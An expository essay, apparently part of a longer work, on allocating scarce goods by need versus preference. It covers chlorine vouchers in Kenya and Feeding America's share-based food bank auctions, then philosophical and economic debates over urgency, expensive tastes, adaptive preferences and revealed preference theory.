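People can show that they want something by making an effort to get it. In *Targeting Health Subsidies through a Nonprice Mechanism* (2016), Dupas, Hoffmann, Kremer and Zwane tested this with free chlorine in Kenya. Some households received a supply directly, while others received vouchers that they had to redeem each month, which took a little effort but no money.

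Giving households vouchers to redeem for chlorine, instead of delivering it directly, cut the amount handed out by 60 percentage points. Yet the share of households with chlorine in their stored water fell by only about one percentage point, because nearly all the households that didn't redeem their vouchers would have left the chlorine unused. For this product, requiring a small errand reduced waste much better than charging a price would have, since charging would also have excluded people who would use the chlorine but couldn't afford it.

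A demanding errand could exclude people in need just as a price does, because a mother with a sick child or a long working day may find the trip harder than her neighbour does. The errand also shows only that a household cares enough to make the trip, which is little help when there isn't enough for everyone who makes it.

Some governments and charities have acted on this research. J-PAL's *Free Distribution or Cost Sharing?* credits the bed-net trial and similar findings for other preventive products with helping to shift policy towards lower user fees.

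### How food banks came to bid for food

Free distribution works best when nearly everyone needs the same thing. Feeding America is a charity that passes donated food to about 210 regional food banks across the United States, and those food banks needed different things at different times. Canice Prendergast, a University of Chicago economist, served on the task force that designed a new system to deal with this, which he describes in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2015).

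Until 2005, Feeding America used the number of people each food bank served, and how poor they were, to calculate how many pounds of food it should get. It offered each truckload to the food bank furthest behind its target. The food bank could refuse, but the load generally still counted toward its target. A pound of potato chips counted the same as a pound of frozen chicken.

On average, food banks got only about a fifth of their food from Feeding America, which knew little about the rest. Feeding America once offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. The Idaho director had the kind of local knowledge that Hayek described, but he could use it only by refusing the potatoes and losing his turn.

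The task force had good reason not to sell the food for dollars, even though that would have let food banks choose. They would have had to raise the money from donors, and food banks in the poorest areas often have the fewest donors. Many food bank directors also distrusted markets, including one who told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank."

The task force settled on an artificial currency called shares, which food banks can spend only on food within the Choice System. Feeding America allots the shares according to need, so a food bank serving more poor people has more to spend. Food banks decide for themselves what to bid on.

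Food banks submit sealed bids, and bidding closes twice a day. The highest bidder wins the load and pays what it bid. At midnight Feeding America hands out all the shares spent that day, again according to need. If food banks spend 100,000 shares in a day, one entitled to 2% of the total gets 2,000 that night, whether or not it bought anything. This redistribution reassured directors who worried that large food banks would take all the best food, because when Los Angeles bids high for a truckload of chicken, most of the shares it spends go to other food banks.

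Bids can also be negative. Donors sometimes want to get rid of food that no food bank is keen to take, and Feeding America doesn't want to offend them by refusing it. A food bank can therefore ask for up to 2,000 shares in return for accepting a load. It might accept bottled water, for example, which takes up warehouse space and volunteers' time, and later spend the shares on something it wants more.

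Smaller and needier food banks can borrow shares without interest when they don't have enough for a load they want. At least half of their later allotments goes towards the debt, and they can't borrow again until they have repaid it. Two small food banks can bid jointly and split a truckload, and any food bank can ask Feeding America's staff to bid on its behalf. A committee can also raise a food bank's allotment by up to half if it faces hardship that the formula doesn't account for, such as a factory closing.

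### What the bids revealed

Once food banks could choose their food, they would give up 116 pounds of fresh produce for one pound of pasta, according to Works in Progress' *How market design can feed the poor*. Produce spoils quickly, and a food bank that already has plenty from local farms may have no use for another truckload, so this trade doesn't show that hungry people have little need for vegetables.

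A food bank with 10% greater need used to receive 10% more pounds of food. Under the Choice System, it received only 4.3% more, according to Works in Progress. But weight had never been a good measure of how well the system met needs, and some food banks were buying less but better food and saving some of their shares. The smaller difference in weight therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the system failed to direct food to the neediest places.

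The supply of food also rose by about 100 million pounds a year. Works in Progress attributes this to the new system. Food banks themselves put 12 million pounds up for sale in the first seven months, which they couldn't do under the old system, but Prendergast finds it hard to tell how much of the remaining increase would have happened anyway.

*Choice by Design*, a working paper by Altmann, estimates how much the change was worth. Altmann had records of 26,617 auctions held between 2014 and 2017, including losing bids, but no records of what food banks had in stock, so he estimated their stocks from their bids. After winning a load, a food bank became about a third less likely to bid on the same type of food over the following days, and then gradually returned to its usual rate. Altmann used patterns like this to model what each food bank wanted at different times, then simulated what would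 have happened under the old queue.

The model's results are in tons of food a day. Zero means that food banks do no better than if Feeding America gave them nothing. The Choice System's value is defined as 320 tons, the average daily supply. To find out where the gain came from, Altmann also simulated two systems between the old queue and the new auctions.

| How Feeding America allocates food | Estimated value (tons a day) |
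|---|---|
| Offers each load to about ten food banks in turn (the old queue) | 215 |
| Offers each load to every food bank in turn | 232 |
| Auctions loads one at a time | 270 |
| Auctions many loads at once (the Choice System) | 320 |

The Choice System is worth 105 tons of food a day more than the old queue. Altmann describes this as equivalent to 32.7% more food, which is 105 tons as a share of the 320 tons now supplied. The gain is nearly half of the 215 tons that the old queue was worth.

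About 16% of the gain comes from offering loads to every food bank. Another 36% comes from bidding, which sends each load to a food bank that values it highly instead of the first to say yes. The remaining 48% comes from auctioning loads in batches. A manager who can see all of the day's food doesn't have to take cereal in the morning without knowing that pasta will turn up in the afternoon. The estimates for bidding and batching are imprecise enough that bidding could matter more than batching.

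On average across the simulations, 87.9% of food banks do better under the Choice System. Most of those that often do worse serve areas with below-average poverty, and they had benefited from the queue by taking food that others turned down. Altmann finds no food bank that is worse off by a statistically significant amount.

Altmann also modeled giving food to food banks at random in proportion to need, with almost no right to refuse it. The simulated result was worse than giving out no food at all, because food banks had to store and handle so much food they couldn't use. An equal ration of bread in wartime is a much safer policy, since everyone eats bread and a loaf takes up little room.

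These figures come from a model, and they leave out fresh produce, most of which Feeding America stopped allocating centrally during the period. The model also assumes that donors would have given the same amount under either system. If the auctions attracted more donations, the true gain is larger. Altmann notes that Prendergast, using a simpler method, estimated the improvement at about 21%.

### Equal budgets and unequal needs

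The philosopher Ronald Dworkin had imagined a similar auction in *What Is Equality? Part 2: Equality of Resources* (1981). Shipwrecked people on an uninhabited island want to divide its resources fairly. Each gets the same number of clamshells to use as money, and they bid for everything on the island until nobody prefers someone else's bundle to their own. Dworkin called this the envy test. An auction meets it more easily than equal portions do, because a person who hates fish can leave it to others and spend her shells on fruit.

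Equal budgets remove much of what makes a rich person's bid misleading. If two islanders have 100 shells each and one bids 40 for a hut while the other bids 10, the gap reflects how much each wants the hut compared with the other things they could buy, rather than a difference in wealth.

Sen's objection to Rawls still applies if one of them must spend 60 of her shells on medicine. Dworkin saw that the auction would be unfair to her. He proposed asking how much insurance people would have bought against such an illness if everyone had faced the same risk of it, and using taxes to pay the sick that amount.

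Feeding America deals with unequal needs more directly, by giving more shares to food banks in poorer and more populous areas. In both schemes, someone has to judge who should have a larger budget without relying on the bids. Bids can show that a food bank wants pasta more than potatoes, but not that it should have been given more shares.

The allotment formula misses some differences between food banks. Altmann estimates that an extra share is worth about four times as much to some food banks as to others, and that this difference has little to do with the poverty measure. It probably arises because some food banks have generous local donors. They can bid high for chicken because they already have plenty of other food, much as the rich patient could bid $100 for the cream. The task force knew about this problem but couldn't agree on how to measure it. It settled for a 10% tax on food that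 food banks resell through the system, reasoning that a food bank with food to sell probably has enough.

Even the fourfold figure depends on Altmann's assumption that all food banks' tastes for individual loads vary to the same degree. Altmann needs this assumption because bids don't show how much a share is worth to different bidders. Robbins raised the same difficulty about comparing people, and using an artificial currency doesn't remove it.

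Even a fair budget can be too small for a particular purchase. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* describes a Missouri food bank that wanted a truckload of baby formula in late 2025, when a government shutdown had disrupted the programmes that usually supply it. A New York food bank won the load for 40,000 shares, more than the Missouri food bank had in its account. The New York food bank may have had more babies to feed, and giving it the formula may have been right. But a food bank's budget depends partly on how many people it serves, while a truckload costs the same for everyone, so the families in Missouri could have needed the formula just as badly even though their food bank couldn't match the winning bid.

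The people who eat the food, including those families, don't bid for it themselves. A food bank manager bids for them, and his bids depend on his warehouse as well as on their hunger. If his refrigerators are full of cheese, he may bid nothing for milk, even though local families are short of it. Altmann uses "needs" to mean both what a food bank wants for its clients and what it has room to store. The estimated gain of 105 tons a day is therefore a gain as food banks judge it, and the model doesn't measure whether the families they serve ate better.

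## Is a stronger want a more urgent claim?

In Feeding America's system, managers bid with shares instead of dollars, but their bids still depended on what they wanted. If everyone had the same amount of money, a dollar were worth the same to each person, and an instrument could measure exactly how strongly each person wanted each thing, bids would rank people by the strength of their desires. They still might not rank people by need, or by how strong a claim each has to other people's help.

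### The man who would rather build than eat

In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon describes a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Suppose strangers could help him with either, at equal burden to themselves. Scanlon grants that someone so devoted may have some claim to help with the monument, but he holds that it is weaker than the man's claim to help in getting enough to eat, however much the monument matters to him.

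The example leaves little room for other explanations. Both desires belong to one man, so differences in wealth and Robbins's doubts about comparing two people's minds don't apply. Helping with either would burden the helpers equally. The only remaining difference is what the desires are for. A subjective standard rests solely on preferences, so anyone using it has to rank the monument above food, as the man does. An objective standard allows food to come first, and it can still include preferences, since Scanlon counts a standard as objective if it also includes anything else, such as effects on health.

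Sen and Williams (1982), in their edited collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*, describe a man whose stronger desire is about somebody else's life. Mr A doesn't want to read a certain book, but he wants even more for Ms B not to read it. They doubt that his wish about her reading matters more than his wish about his own, because what she reads is her business. They also point out that someone could think a thing matters only if somebody wants it, without thinking that it matters in proportion to how much they want it. But on this view, oddly, a thing could matter a great deal as long as one person wanted it slightly, and then not matter at all once that person stopped.

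Scanlon's monument example is about strangers, and friends may owe each other more. *The Status of Well-Being* (Scanlon 1996) considers someone with good reason to become an artist or a labour organiser, even though the career may leave him worse off. His friends and family may have reason to help him anyway. People owe less to others in general, such as relieving pain and distress when they can do so without great sacrifice. The builder's brother might therefore have good reason to carry stones for him, while a taxpayer in another town has little or none. The builder wants the monument just as much in both cases, so the strength of his desire can't explain the difference.

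Porter (2024), in *Enacted appreciation and the meta-normative structure of urgency*, notes that Scanlon uses "urgent" and "important" interchangeably and gives time no special role. A slow illness can be urgent in Scanlon's sense, unlike a sale that ends at midnight.

### Why should food come first?

Most people agree with Scanlon about the monument, but it is hard to explain why he is right without arguing in a circle. One explanation is that people have a duty to keep strangers from going hungry but no duty to help them build monuments. The natural justification for that duty, though, is that hunger is more urgent, which is what the duty was supposed to explain. Scanlon worried about this kind of circle in 1975.

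By 1996 Scanlon was less troubled. He now held that the measures of well-being people use in moral argument are already moral ideas. Rawls's list of primary goods, for example, covers only what Rawls thinks social institutions are responsible for providing. An argument for a moral principle is circular if it assumes that same principle, but it can rely on other moral ideas without being circular. Scanlon thinks it unrealistic to demand an argument that relies on none.

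This deals with the logical problem, but it won't persuade a builder who also rejects the other moral ideas. Scanlon's lecture contains a better argument for him. When people choose principles for everyone, they don't yet know what each person's aims will be, so they can appeal to kinds of help that everybody has reason to want. Neither the builder nor a follower of some other god can lift stones if he is starving. Both have a reason to accept a rule that puts food first, but only the builder has a reason to accept a rule that puts this monument first.

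### What counts as a need

Theories of need are attempts to specify which kinds of help belong on such a list. Wiggins calls a need vital if going without the thing would do serious harm, the need is hard to change, and hardly anything else would meet it. A diabetic's need for insulin easily meets these conditions. The builder's need for marble probably doesn't, since limestone might do.

Frankfurt asks whether a need depends on a desire and, if so, whether the person could give up that desire. A sick person needs medicine whatever he wants. The builder's need for marble has no special moral force if it depends on a wish he could give up. But if he can't give up his devotion, he needs the marble much as an addict needs a dose. This gives the builder a better case than Scanlon does. His case depends on whether he can give up the desire, though, and people can give up some very strong desires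 but not some quite mild ones.

Braybrooke defines needs as whatever people must have in order to take on four social roles, if they choose to. The roles are citizen, parent, householder and worker. His list of needs includes food, water, rest, companionship, education, recreation and freedom from constant fear. A monk who will never be a parent or a householder still needs these things, because the test is whether he has a real choice. Braybrooke contrasts these "course-of-life" needs with "adventitious" ones, which come from a particular project, such as the need for marble to build a monument.

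None of these accounts measures need by appetite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who needs 2,000 kilocalories a day for a healthy life and has only 1,500. Her claim is for the missing 500, and it would be the same whether she was ravenous or had stopped noticing her hunger.

Barry's objection that needs are merely instrumental, even if correct, doesn't show that a stronger desire is a more urgent claim. People could stop talking about needs and argue about purposes instead, but they would still have to decide whether a stranger's health gives them more reason to help than a stranger's monument does.

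The charge that needs are elastic is more serious. Philosophers can explain some of the variety in what people need by distinguishing a need from the things that satisfy it. Everyone needs protection from hazards in the environment, but an Inuit hunter and a farmer in a malarial region need different kinds. The distinction helps less with medicine, where each new treatment adds to what sick people must have to avoid harm, and no health budget could pay for everything. Defenders of need rightly reply that needs differ in weight and that a government can meet them in part, but a list of needs doesn't include the weights, so somebody has to set them.

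### Expensive tastes

Suppose two sisters share $200 and their parents want them to be equally satisfied. Each gets one unit of satisfaction for every $5 she spends, so each receives $100 and reaches 20 units. Then one of them learns to love champagne and needs $15 for each unit. To make them equal again, the parents must give her $150 and her sister $50, which leaves both at 10 units. Her sister now has half the money and half the satisfaction she had before, although her own tastes haven't changed.

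In the companion to his article about the island auction, Dworkin used cases like this to argue against the idea that justice requires equal welfare. He thought each person should have a fair share of resources and pay for her own tastes out of it. The champagne lover wants more than she did before, but that gives her no claim to more of her sister's money. Dworkin made an exception for cravings a person wishes she didn't have, which he treated more like a disability.

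The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in 1989 that some people can't help having expensive tastes. In his example, Paul loves photography and Fred loves fishing, which is cheaper. Paul hates fishing and never chose to. Cohen thought an egalitarian should subsidise Paul's photography. Dworkin thought people should bear the cost of tastes they identify with, whether or not they chose them, so he and Cohen could disagree about the subsidy even if they agreed on every fact about how Paul acquired his taste.

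A utilitarian would give all $200 in this example to the sister with cheap tastes, because each dollar gives her three times as much satisfaction and utilitarians want to maximise total satisfaction, not equalise it. That would discourage expensive tastes such as champagne. But suppose the other sister needs $15 for each unit of satisfaction because she is ill and has to spend $10 of it on treatment. The numbers are the same, so the utilitarian would still give her nothing. Sen made this objection to utilitarianism with the example of a disabled person who gets less satisfaction from each dollar than other people do. To treat the two cases differently, the parents have to consider why she needs the money as well as how satisfied it makes her.

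Cohen's concern with choice also raises an awkward question about the builder. Suppose he is given money for food, spends it on stone and goes hungry as a result. Luck egalitarians think justice requires compensation only for disadvantages that people aren't responsible for, so they have to say he has no claim of justice to more food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Elizabeth Anderson's objection that this is harsh because it abandons people who have been careless. If urgency depends on the harm he faces now, he still has an urgent claim, though others may reasonably ask how often they must meet it.

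### Sour grapes

An expensive taste makes a person's desire stronger than their claim, but deprivation can make it weaker. The philosopher Jon Elster begins his essay in Sen and Williams's collection with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If only his preferences count, he loses nothing by going without. But he holds those preferences because he can't have the grapes, so it seems wrong to use them to justify keeping the grapes from him. Elster calls this adjustment of preferences to what is available adaptive preference formation.

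Sen found a possible case of people getting used to poor health in a survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, even though widows were some of the most deprived people in the region. The widows are unlikely to have been so much healthier. Some may have come to regard feeling unwell as normal, though others may have been unwilling to complain to an interviewer.

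Martha Nussbaum, who developed Sen's ideas into a list of things every person should be able to do and be, described a village in Andhra Pradesh where women were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. By her account, they didn't consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy until a government programme came to the village, and then they became much more discontented.

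Cash alone wouldn't correct the bids of people in this position. Suppose a widow and a widower are equally anaemic and, after each receives $50, a dollar is worth the same to both. They then have the same λ in the formula from the pharmacy example. But she regards her tiredness as part of life and bids $2 for a course of iron tablets, while he bids $20. Her bid is lower because a bid reflects the benefit, b, only as the bidder sees it. Weitzman's measure of need has the same weakness.

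Contentment with little isn't always adaptation in Elster's sense. A Stoic or a Buddhist may deliberately train himself to want less, whereas the fox's preferences change without his intending it. A person who tries something and learns that she dislikes it isn't adapting either. Elster suggests that learning tends to last, while an adapted preference may switch back when circumstances do. If a farm worker who prefers the country moves to the city, comes to prefer it, and then prefers the country again when he returns, he has probably just been adapting to wherever he is.

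Elster also suggests a test of whether someone has adapted. If a person wants to do something and knows she is free not to, she doesn't want it merely because she has no alternative. Her preference may have other dubious causes, but it isn't sour grapes. The test is hard to apply to the very poor, who often have no alternative.

### The case for going by what people want

Harsanyi, whose essay is in the same collection, defends preferences with what he calls the principle of preference autonomy. He says the ultimate criterion for what is good or bad for someone can only be that person's own wants and preferences. He would correct preferences that rest on factual mistakes or careless reasoning, but still by reference to what the person would want without those errors.

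Harsanyi also thinks that strong desires deserve priority, other things being equal. If someone risks his life to escape a despotic government that has barred him from university, Harsanyi takes the risk as good evidence of how much an education means to him, and sees nothing wrong with giving high priority to helping him get one. This is persuasive, but education is also on Braybrooke's list of needs. A man who took the same risk to build his monument would give the same evidence of desire, yet far fewer people would feel that strangers ought to pay for it.

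Harsanyi himself excludes desires that stem from sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when a person would still have them after careful thought, because he bases utilitarian morality on goodwill towards others. But if a desire's content can decide whether it counts at all, it is hard to see why content could never affect how much it counts. He says a satisfactory theory of legitimate and illegitimate interests would be a major step forward for utilitarians, but leaves it for another occasion.

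Harsanyi's position is stronger on the question of who should decide what another person needs. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he recalls that Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. An official with a list of needs would probably have put pain relief near the top, and would have been wrong about what mattered most to Freud. Officials make such mistakes even when they mean well, and those who don't can use the power to define needs as an excuse to run other people's lives.

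Bruenig (2013), in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, similarly criticizes people who use the monument example to argue for giving the poor goods instead of cash. He regards a cash transfer as income that belongs to the recipient, as a wage does. He argues that if spending money on religious monuments is so bad, the government should ban it for rich and poor alike. He is right that the example doesn't justify controlling what poor people buy. But Scanlon's claim is about how strong a reason strangers have to help. A government could use need to decide how much money each person gets and then let the builder spend his share on a monument.

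Braybrooke and the social scientists Len Doyal and Ian Gough would also give people in need a part in deciding what counts as a need and how to meet it. This helps less when people have adapted to deprivation, since the women in the village Nussbaum describes might not have asked for clean water. Nussbaum would make sure that people can have certain things and leave them free to refuse. A clinic can stay open for a widow who never asked for it without forcing her to take iron tablets. Some paternalism remains, because the clinic costs money that she might have preferred to receive in cash.

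Other critics think talk of adaptation insults the poor. In 2002 the philosopher Uma Narayan objected to outsiders who see women who veil and live in seclusion as dupes of patriarchy. Many of these women dislike parts of the practice and value others, and they know what would happen to them if they defied it. A wife who eats last and says she doesn't mind may still want more food very much, but have good reason not to ask for it in front of her husband's family. In that case she has chosen sensibly among bad options, and someone who treats her as confused will offer her lessons when she needs an income of her own.

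The objection is a good one against anyone who infers adaptation just because a poor person seems content. Elster agrees that we usually can't tell from a preference alone how someone came to have it. But the widow's claim to treatment doesn't depend on a theory about her mind. A blood test can show that she is anaemic, and her claim is then as strong as that of a man with the same result, whether she has adapted, is keeping quiet or has never heard of iron tablets.

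### What evidence can settle

Doctors can test whether the widow is anaemic, and researchers could give her free tablets for a few months and then see what she would pay for more. Whether the builder could give up his devotion, or Paul his dislike of fishing, is also a factual question, but a harder one. Evidence can't show how much a stranger owes the builder, or whether Paul should pay for a taste he couldn't help, because those disagreements are about values.

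Elster's example of the Industrial Revolution raises both kinds of question at once. Suppose people's total satisfaction was 100 units before it, because they wanted little. Industry made them richer but increased their wants even more, so their satisfaction fell to 80, yet nobody wanted to go back. A utilitarian who uses only people's rankings can't say whether the change was good, because people preferred the old life before it and the new life after it. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction must call it bad. Elster rejects that verdict because people had gained wants that were more truly their own, and he thinks such a gain in autonomy can sometimes outweigh a loss of satisfaction. If it never could, he says, tranquillisers would be an acceptable solution to society's problems.

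Historians would have to establish whether people became more frustrated, and why. A study of American soldiers found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that frequent promotions had raised the men's hopes too high. Elster adds that men once resigned to their rank may have come to feel free to want a better one. If industrial workers were frustrated only because they expected too much, a utilitarian could dismiss their frustration as the result of a mistake, and the conflict between satisfaction and autonomy might disappear. Elster admits that this leaves a gap in his argument. But if the workers judged their chances correctly and were unhappy because they now wanted more, people would still disagree about whether the loss of satisfaction was worth it, even if historians could measure it exactly.

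## Does a choice show what the chooser would want on reflection?

Harsanyi wanted to rely on the preferences people would have if they made no factual mistakes and reasoned carefully. Nobody can observe those preferences directly, so in practice arguments for following people's preferences tend to become arguments for following their choices, which economists can observe. Whether that step is sound depends on how much people's choices reveal about what they would want on reflection.

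### Samuelson's test of consistency

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory, later called revealed preference theory, that starts from what people buy at different prices. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the bundle she bought. Her choices are consistent as long as she never buys the other bundle when she could have afforded the first, a condition economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference.

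Suppose bundle A is four loaves and two cheeses, and bundle B is two loaves and three cheeses. In January, a loaf and a cheese each cost $2. The shopper buys A for $12 although B would have cost her only $10, so she reveals a preference for A. In February, bread costs $3 and cheese costs $1, and she spends her entire $9 budget on B. This is consistent with her January choice because A would have cost $14. In March, bread costs $1 and cheese costs $3, so A costs $10 and B costs $11. If she buys B, she breaks the condition, because she could have bought A for less.

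When there are more than two goods, a shopper can pass this test for every pair of bundles and still choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Economists therefore use a stronger condition that rules out such cycles. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases meets a version of this condition exactly when some utility function fits it, meaning that each bundle can be given a number so that the shopper always bought the affordable bundle with the highest number.

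Consistent choices fit some ranking, but they don't show why a shopper chose as she did. She might be buying what she likes, following a diet she hates or working through a list for a neighbour. A man who has bought the same brand of cigarettes every Friday for twenty years chooses consistently whether he loves smoking or wishes every week that he could stop.

The test can also be impossible to fail. Suppose prices stay the same, the shopper's income rises, and she always spends all of it. Whatever she buys with the larger income costs more than she had before, so she can't have rejected it earlier, and she would look consistent even if she chose at random.

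### Commitment, habit and the menu

Amartya Sen objected that people often choose things for reasons other than preferring them. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he distinguished sympathy from commitment. A woman acts from sympathy if other people's suffering distresses her and she helps them partly to relieve her own distress. She acts from commitment if she helps because she thinks the suffering is wrong, even though helping won't make her feel better, and she may then knowingly choose what is worse for her.

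Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, then complains when he takes the large apple. The second asks which one the first would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. The complaint makes sense if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness while wanting the large one. An observer who saw him take the small apple would have wrongly concluded that he preferred it.

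People also choose from habit, without comparing their options. A man who buys the same newspaper every morning might enjoy a different one more, but he hasn't read any others in years.

Sen later showed that reasonable people can break the consistency condition. A guest who sees one apple in a bowl leaves it because she doesn't want to take the last one, but if there are two, she takes one. Adding an apple that she doesn't take reverses her choice between an apple and nothing. People can also learn something from the menu. Someone who would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea may go home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine.

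An economist can preserve the condition by treating "taking an apple" and "taking the last apple" as different options. But he distinguishes them because he understands manners, and Samuelson wanted a method that didn't depend on such knowledge. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, explain that if economists wrote every feature of a situation into the description of the options, no option would appear in more than one situation. Choices could then never conflict, but they would also give little guidance about any other decision.

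### What the chooser believes

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that a choice depends on belief as well as preference. Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead, so his choice doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with her.

Even without false beliefs, the same act can fit many combinations of belief and desire. Suppose carrying an umbrella lowers a woman's well-being by 1 unit, and getting soaked would lower it by L units. If she thinks the chance of rain is p, she takes the umbrella whenever pL is more than 1. A woman who thinks rain is 50% likely and puts L at 3 takes her umbrella, and so does a woman who thinks it is 2% likely and puts L at 60. The first hardly minds getting wet and the second dreads it, but a neighbour who sees them both leave with umbrellas can't tell this difference from their choices.

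Economists can sometimes separate a person's preferences from his mistaken beliefs by observing more of his choices. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a method that Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed. If a person prefers more money to less, the bets he accepts on an event show how likely he thinks it is. When his estimate differs from the actual frequency, Kőszegi and Rabin count this as a mistaken belief and work out what he would have chosen with the correct one. The method requires an assumption about what he wants, and economists have none as safe as "he prefers more money to less" for how he weighs a cigarette now against his health at seventy.

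### When the question changes the answer

Sen and Hausman thought that choices can be a poor guide to a person's preferences. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence that people sometimes don't even have a settled preference until someone asks for one.

Researchers asked people about pairs of bets like these. The safe bet has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The long shot has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. On average, each pays about $3.85. When people choose which bet to play, many take the safe one. But when they name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, many of the same people ask more for the long shot.

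Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but the lowest price she would accept is $3.50 for the safe bet and $5 for the long shot. Her prices imply that she should prefer the long shot, which contradicts her choice.

A common explanation is that people asked to name a price start from the size of the prize, because both are sums of money, and don't adjust enough for the odds. When they choose, they focus more on the chance of winning. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that flaws in the psychologists' experiments caused the effect, but they found it again in 1979 when they ran their own experiments with tighter controls.

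Willingness to pay and choice can therefore rank two things in opposite orders for the same person. A similar problem arises in an experiment in which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler handed out coffee mugs. In one version, students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students selling a mug they already had valued it at a median of $7.12, although everyone would go home with either a mug or money. Infante and colleagues point out that even if this difference is irrational, it doesn't follow that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low.

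Some preferences are much firmer than this. Energy companies in some markets sell the same product at different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that these customers are mistaken, because they would surely rather pay less for the same thing. No comparable fact determines what a mug is worth to someone. An analyst looking for a considered preference may therefore find a clear one that the person failed to act on, or none at all.

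### A smoker who meant to stop

Suppose a man decides on Sunday to stop smoking and throws away his cigarettes. On Wednesday he passes his usual shop and buys a pack, though if asked he would say that he still meant to stop. Economists will see these choices as conflicting only if they treat a pack as the same good on both days. If they treat Wednesday's pack as a different good, they will have no reason to think that he wanted anything other than what he bought.

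In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt looked for the answer in people's desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette but also want his desire to stop to be the one he acts on, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. If he smokes anyway, he acts on a desire that he doesn't want to act on. Frankfurt contrasts this unwilling addict with a willing one, who is glad to have his craving, and with a "wanton", who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. All three would buy the same pack, so the purchase doesn't show whether the buyer wants to act on his craving.

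Frankfurt's account uses only desires the smoker already has, but a desire about a desire can be as misguided as any other. A man brought up to think it shameful to be attracted to other men may wish that he weren't. His wish is second-order, yet it doesn't obviously represent him better than the attraction does. Asking whether he endorses the wish only brings in a third-order desire, which raises the same question. Frankfurt thought a person could end the series by committing himself decisively to one of his desires. This does end it, but people also make such commitments out of fear or ignorance.

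Richard Brandt's test of a preference is to picture the relevant facts vividly and see whether the preference changes. In a summary of his essay in *Preferences*, edited by Fehige and Wessels (1998), he explains that people come to want the kinds of things they have associated with pleasure. The smoker may want cigarettes partly because he has had them with coffee and friends for twenty years. Brandt lists seven defects that reflection can expose, such as overlooking something unpleasant about the object, relying on a false belief, or being in a temporary state like a craving. If reflecting on such defects changes a preference, the facts count against it.

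If the smoker pictures his father's last years with emphysema and no longer wants the pack, his desire fails Brandt's test. But since many smokers know the risks well, he is quite likely to picture those years and want a cigarette as much as ever. His desire then passes the test, even though he regards buying the pack as a failure.

Peter Railton's version avoids this result by treating the informed self as an adviser. On this view, the smoker's good is whatever a fully and vividly informed version of himself, free of errors in reasoning, would want him to want in his actual situation. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids. The wording is roundabout because what an informed person wants for himself can be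 irrelevant to someone who lacks the information. A fully informed smoker has no use for a leaflet about nicotine patches, but he might want his ordinary self to read one.

The informed smoker would probably want his ordinary self to want to stop, however strong the craving. He might not if his ordinary self were ninety and dying, and had resolved to quit only to please his daughter. Railton's standard depends on the person, so it can differ from medical advice.

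Harsanyi's test of a person's true preferences requires correct facts, careful reasoning and a state of mind well suited to rational choice. The last condition covers the craving, since a man who feels it is in a poor state to choose. It also gives an observer a lot of discretion. Grief, excitement and love affect judgement too, and anyone who calls them unsuited to rational choice can set aside most of the decisions people care about.

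### Discarding only the bad choices

Bernheim and Rangel try to avoid these hypothetical selves. They start with actual choices and rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, a criterion they call unambiguous choice. When choices conflict, they leave the options unranked. An economist using this rule never overrules a person's choices, but often can't say which option is better.

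If the smoker's choices on Sunday and Wednesday both count, the rule gives no answer about him. Some people would trust his choice on Sunday, because he was calm and far from temptation. Others would trust his choice on Wednesday, because they think people overthink a pleasure from a distance and appreciate it properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel hold that his choices alone can't settle this dispute.

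Letting him choose which of his choices should count would not settle the question. He would have to make that choice before the moment of temptation, so it would be another calm choice, and whether to trust calm choices is the point in dispute. Giving it priority would require a further choice to justify it, and so on without end. Frankfurt's account faces a similar regress of desires.

Bernheim and Rangel would therefore use other evidence, but only to decide which choices to discard. They discard a choice if the person misperceived his options, for instance because he overlooked one, forgot a relevant fact or wrongly predicted what would follow. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road and get hit by traffic from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that these visitors want to be hit, so an economist can discard that choice and rely on the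 choices they make when they have noticed the traffic.

Bernheim and Rangel cite evidence from neuroscience that part of the brain learns which cues predict rewards, and that repeated use of an addictive drug makes this part malfunction when the user meets cues connected with the drug. They conclude that economists should rely on choices the user makes away from those cues, such as arrangements to bind himself in advance. The familiar shop is a cue, so economists would disregard the smoker's purchase there on Wednesday and count only his decision to throw away his cigarettes, which favours stopping.

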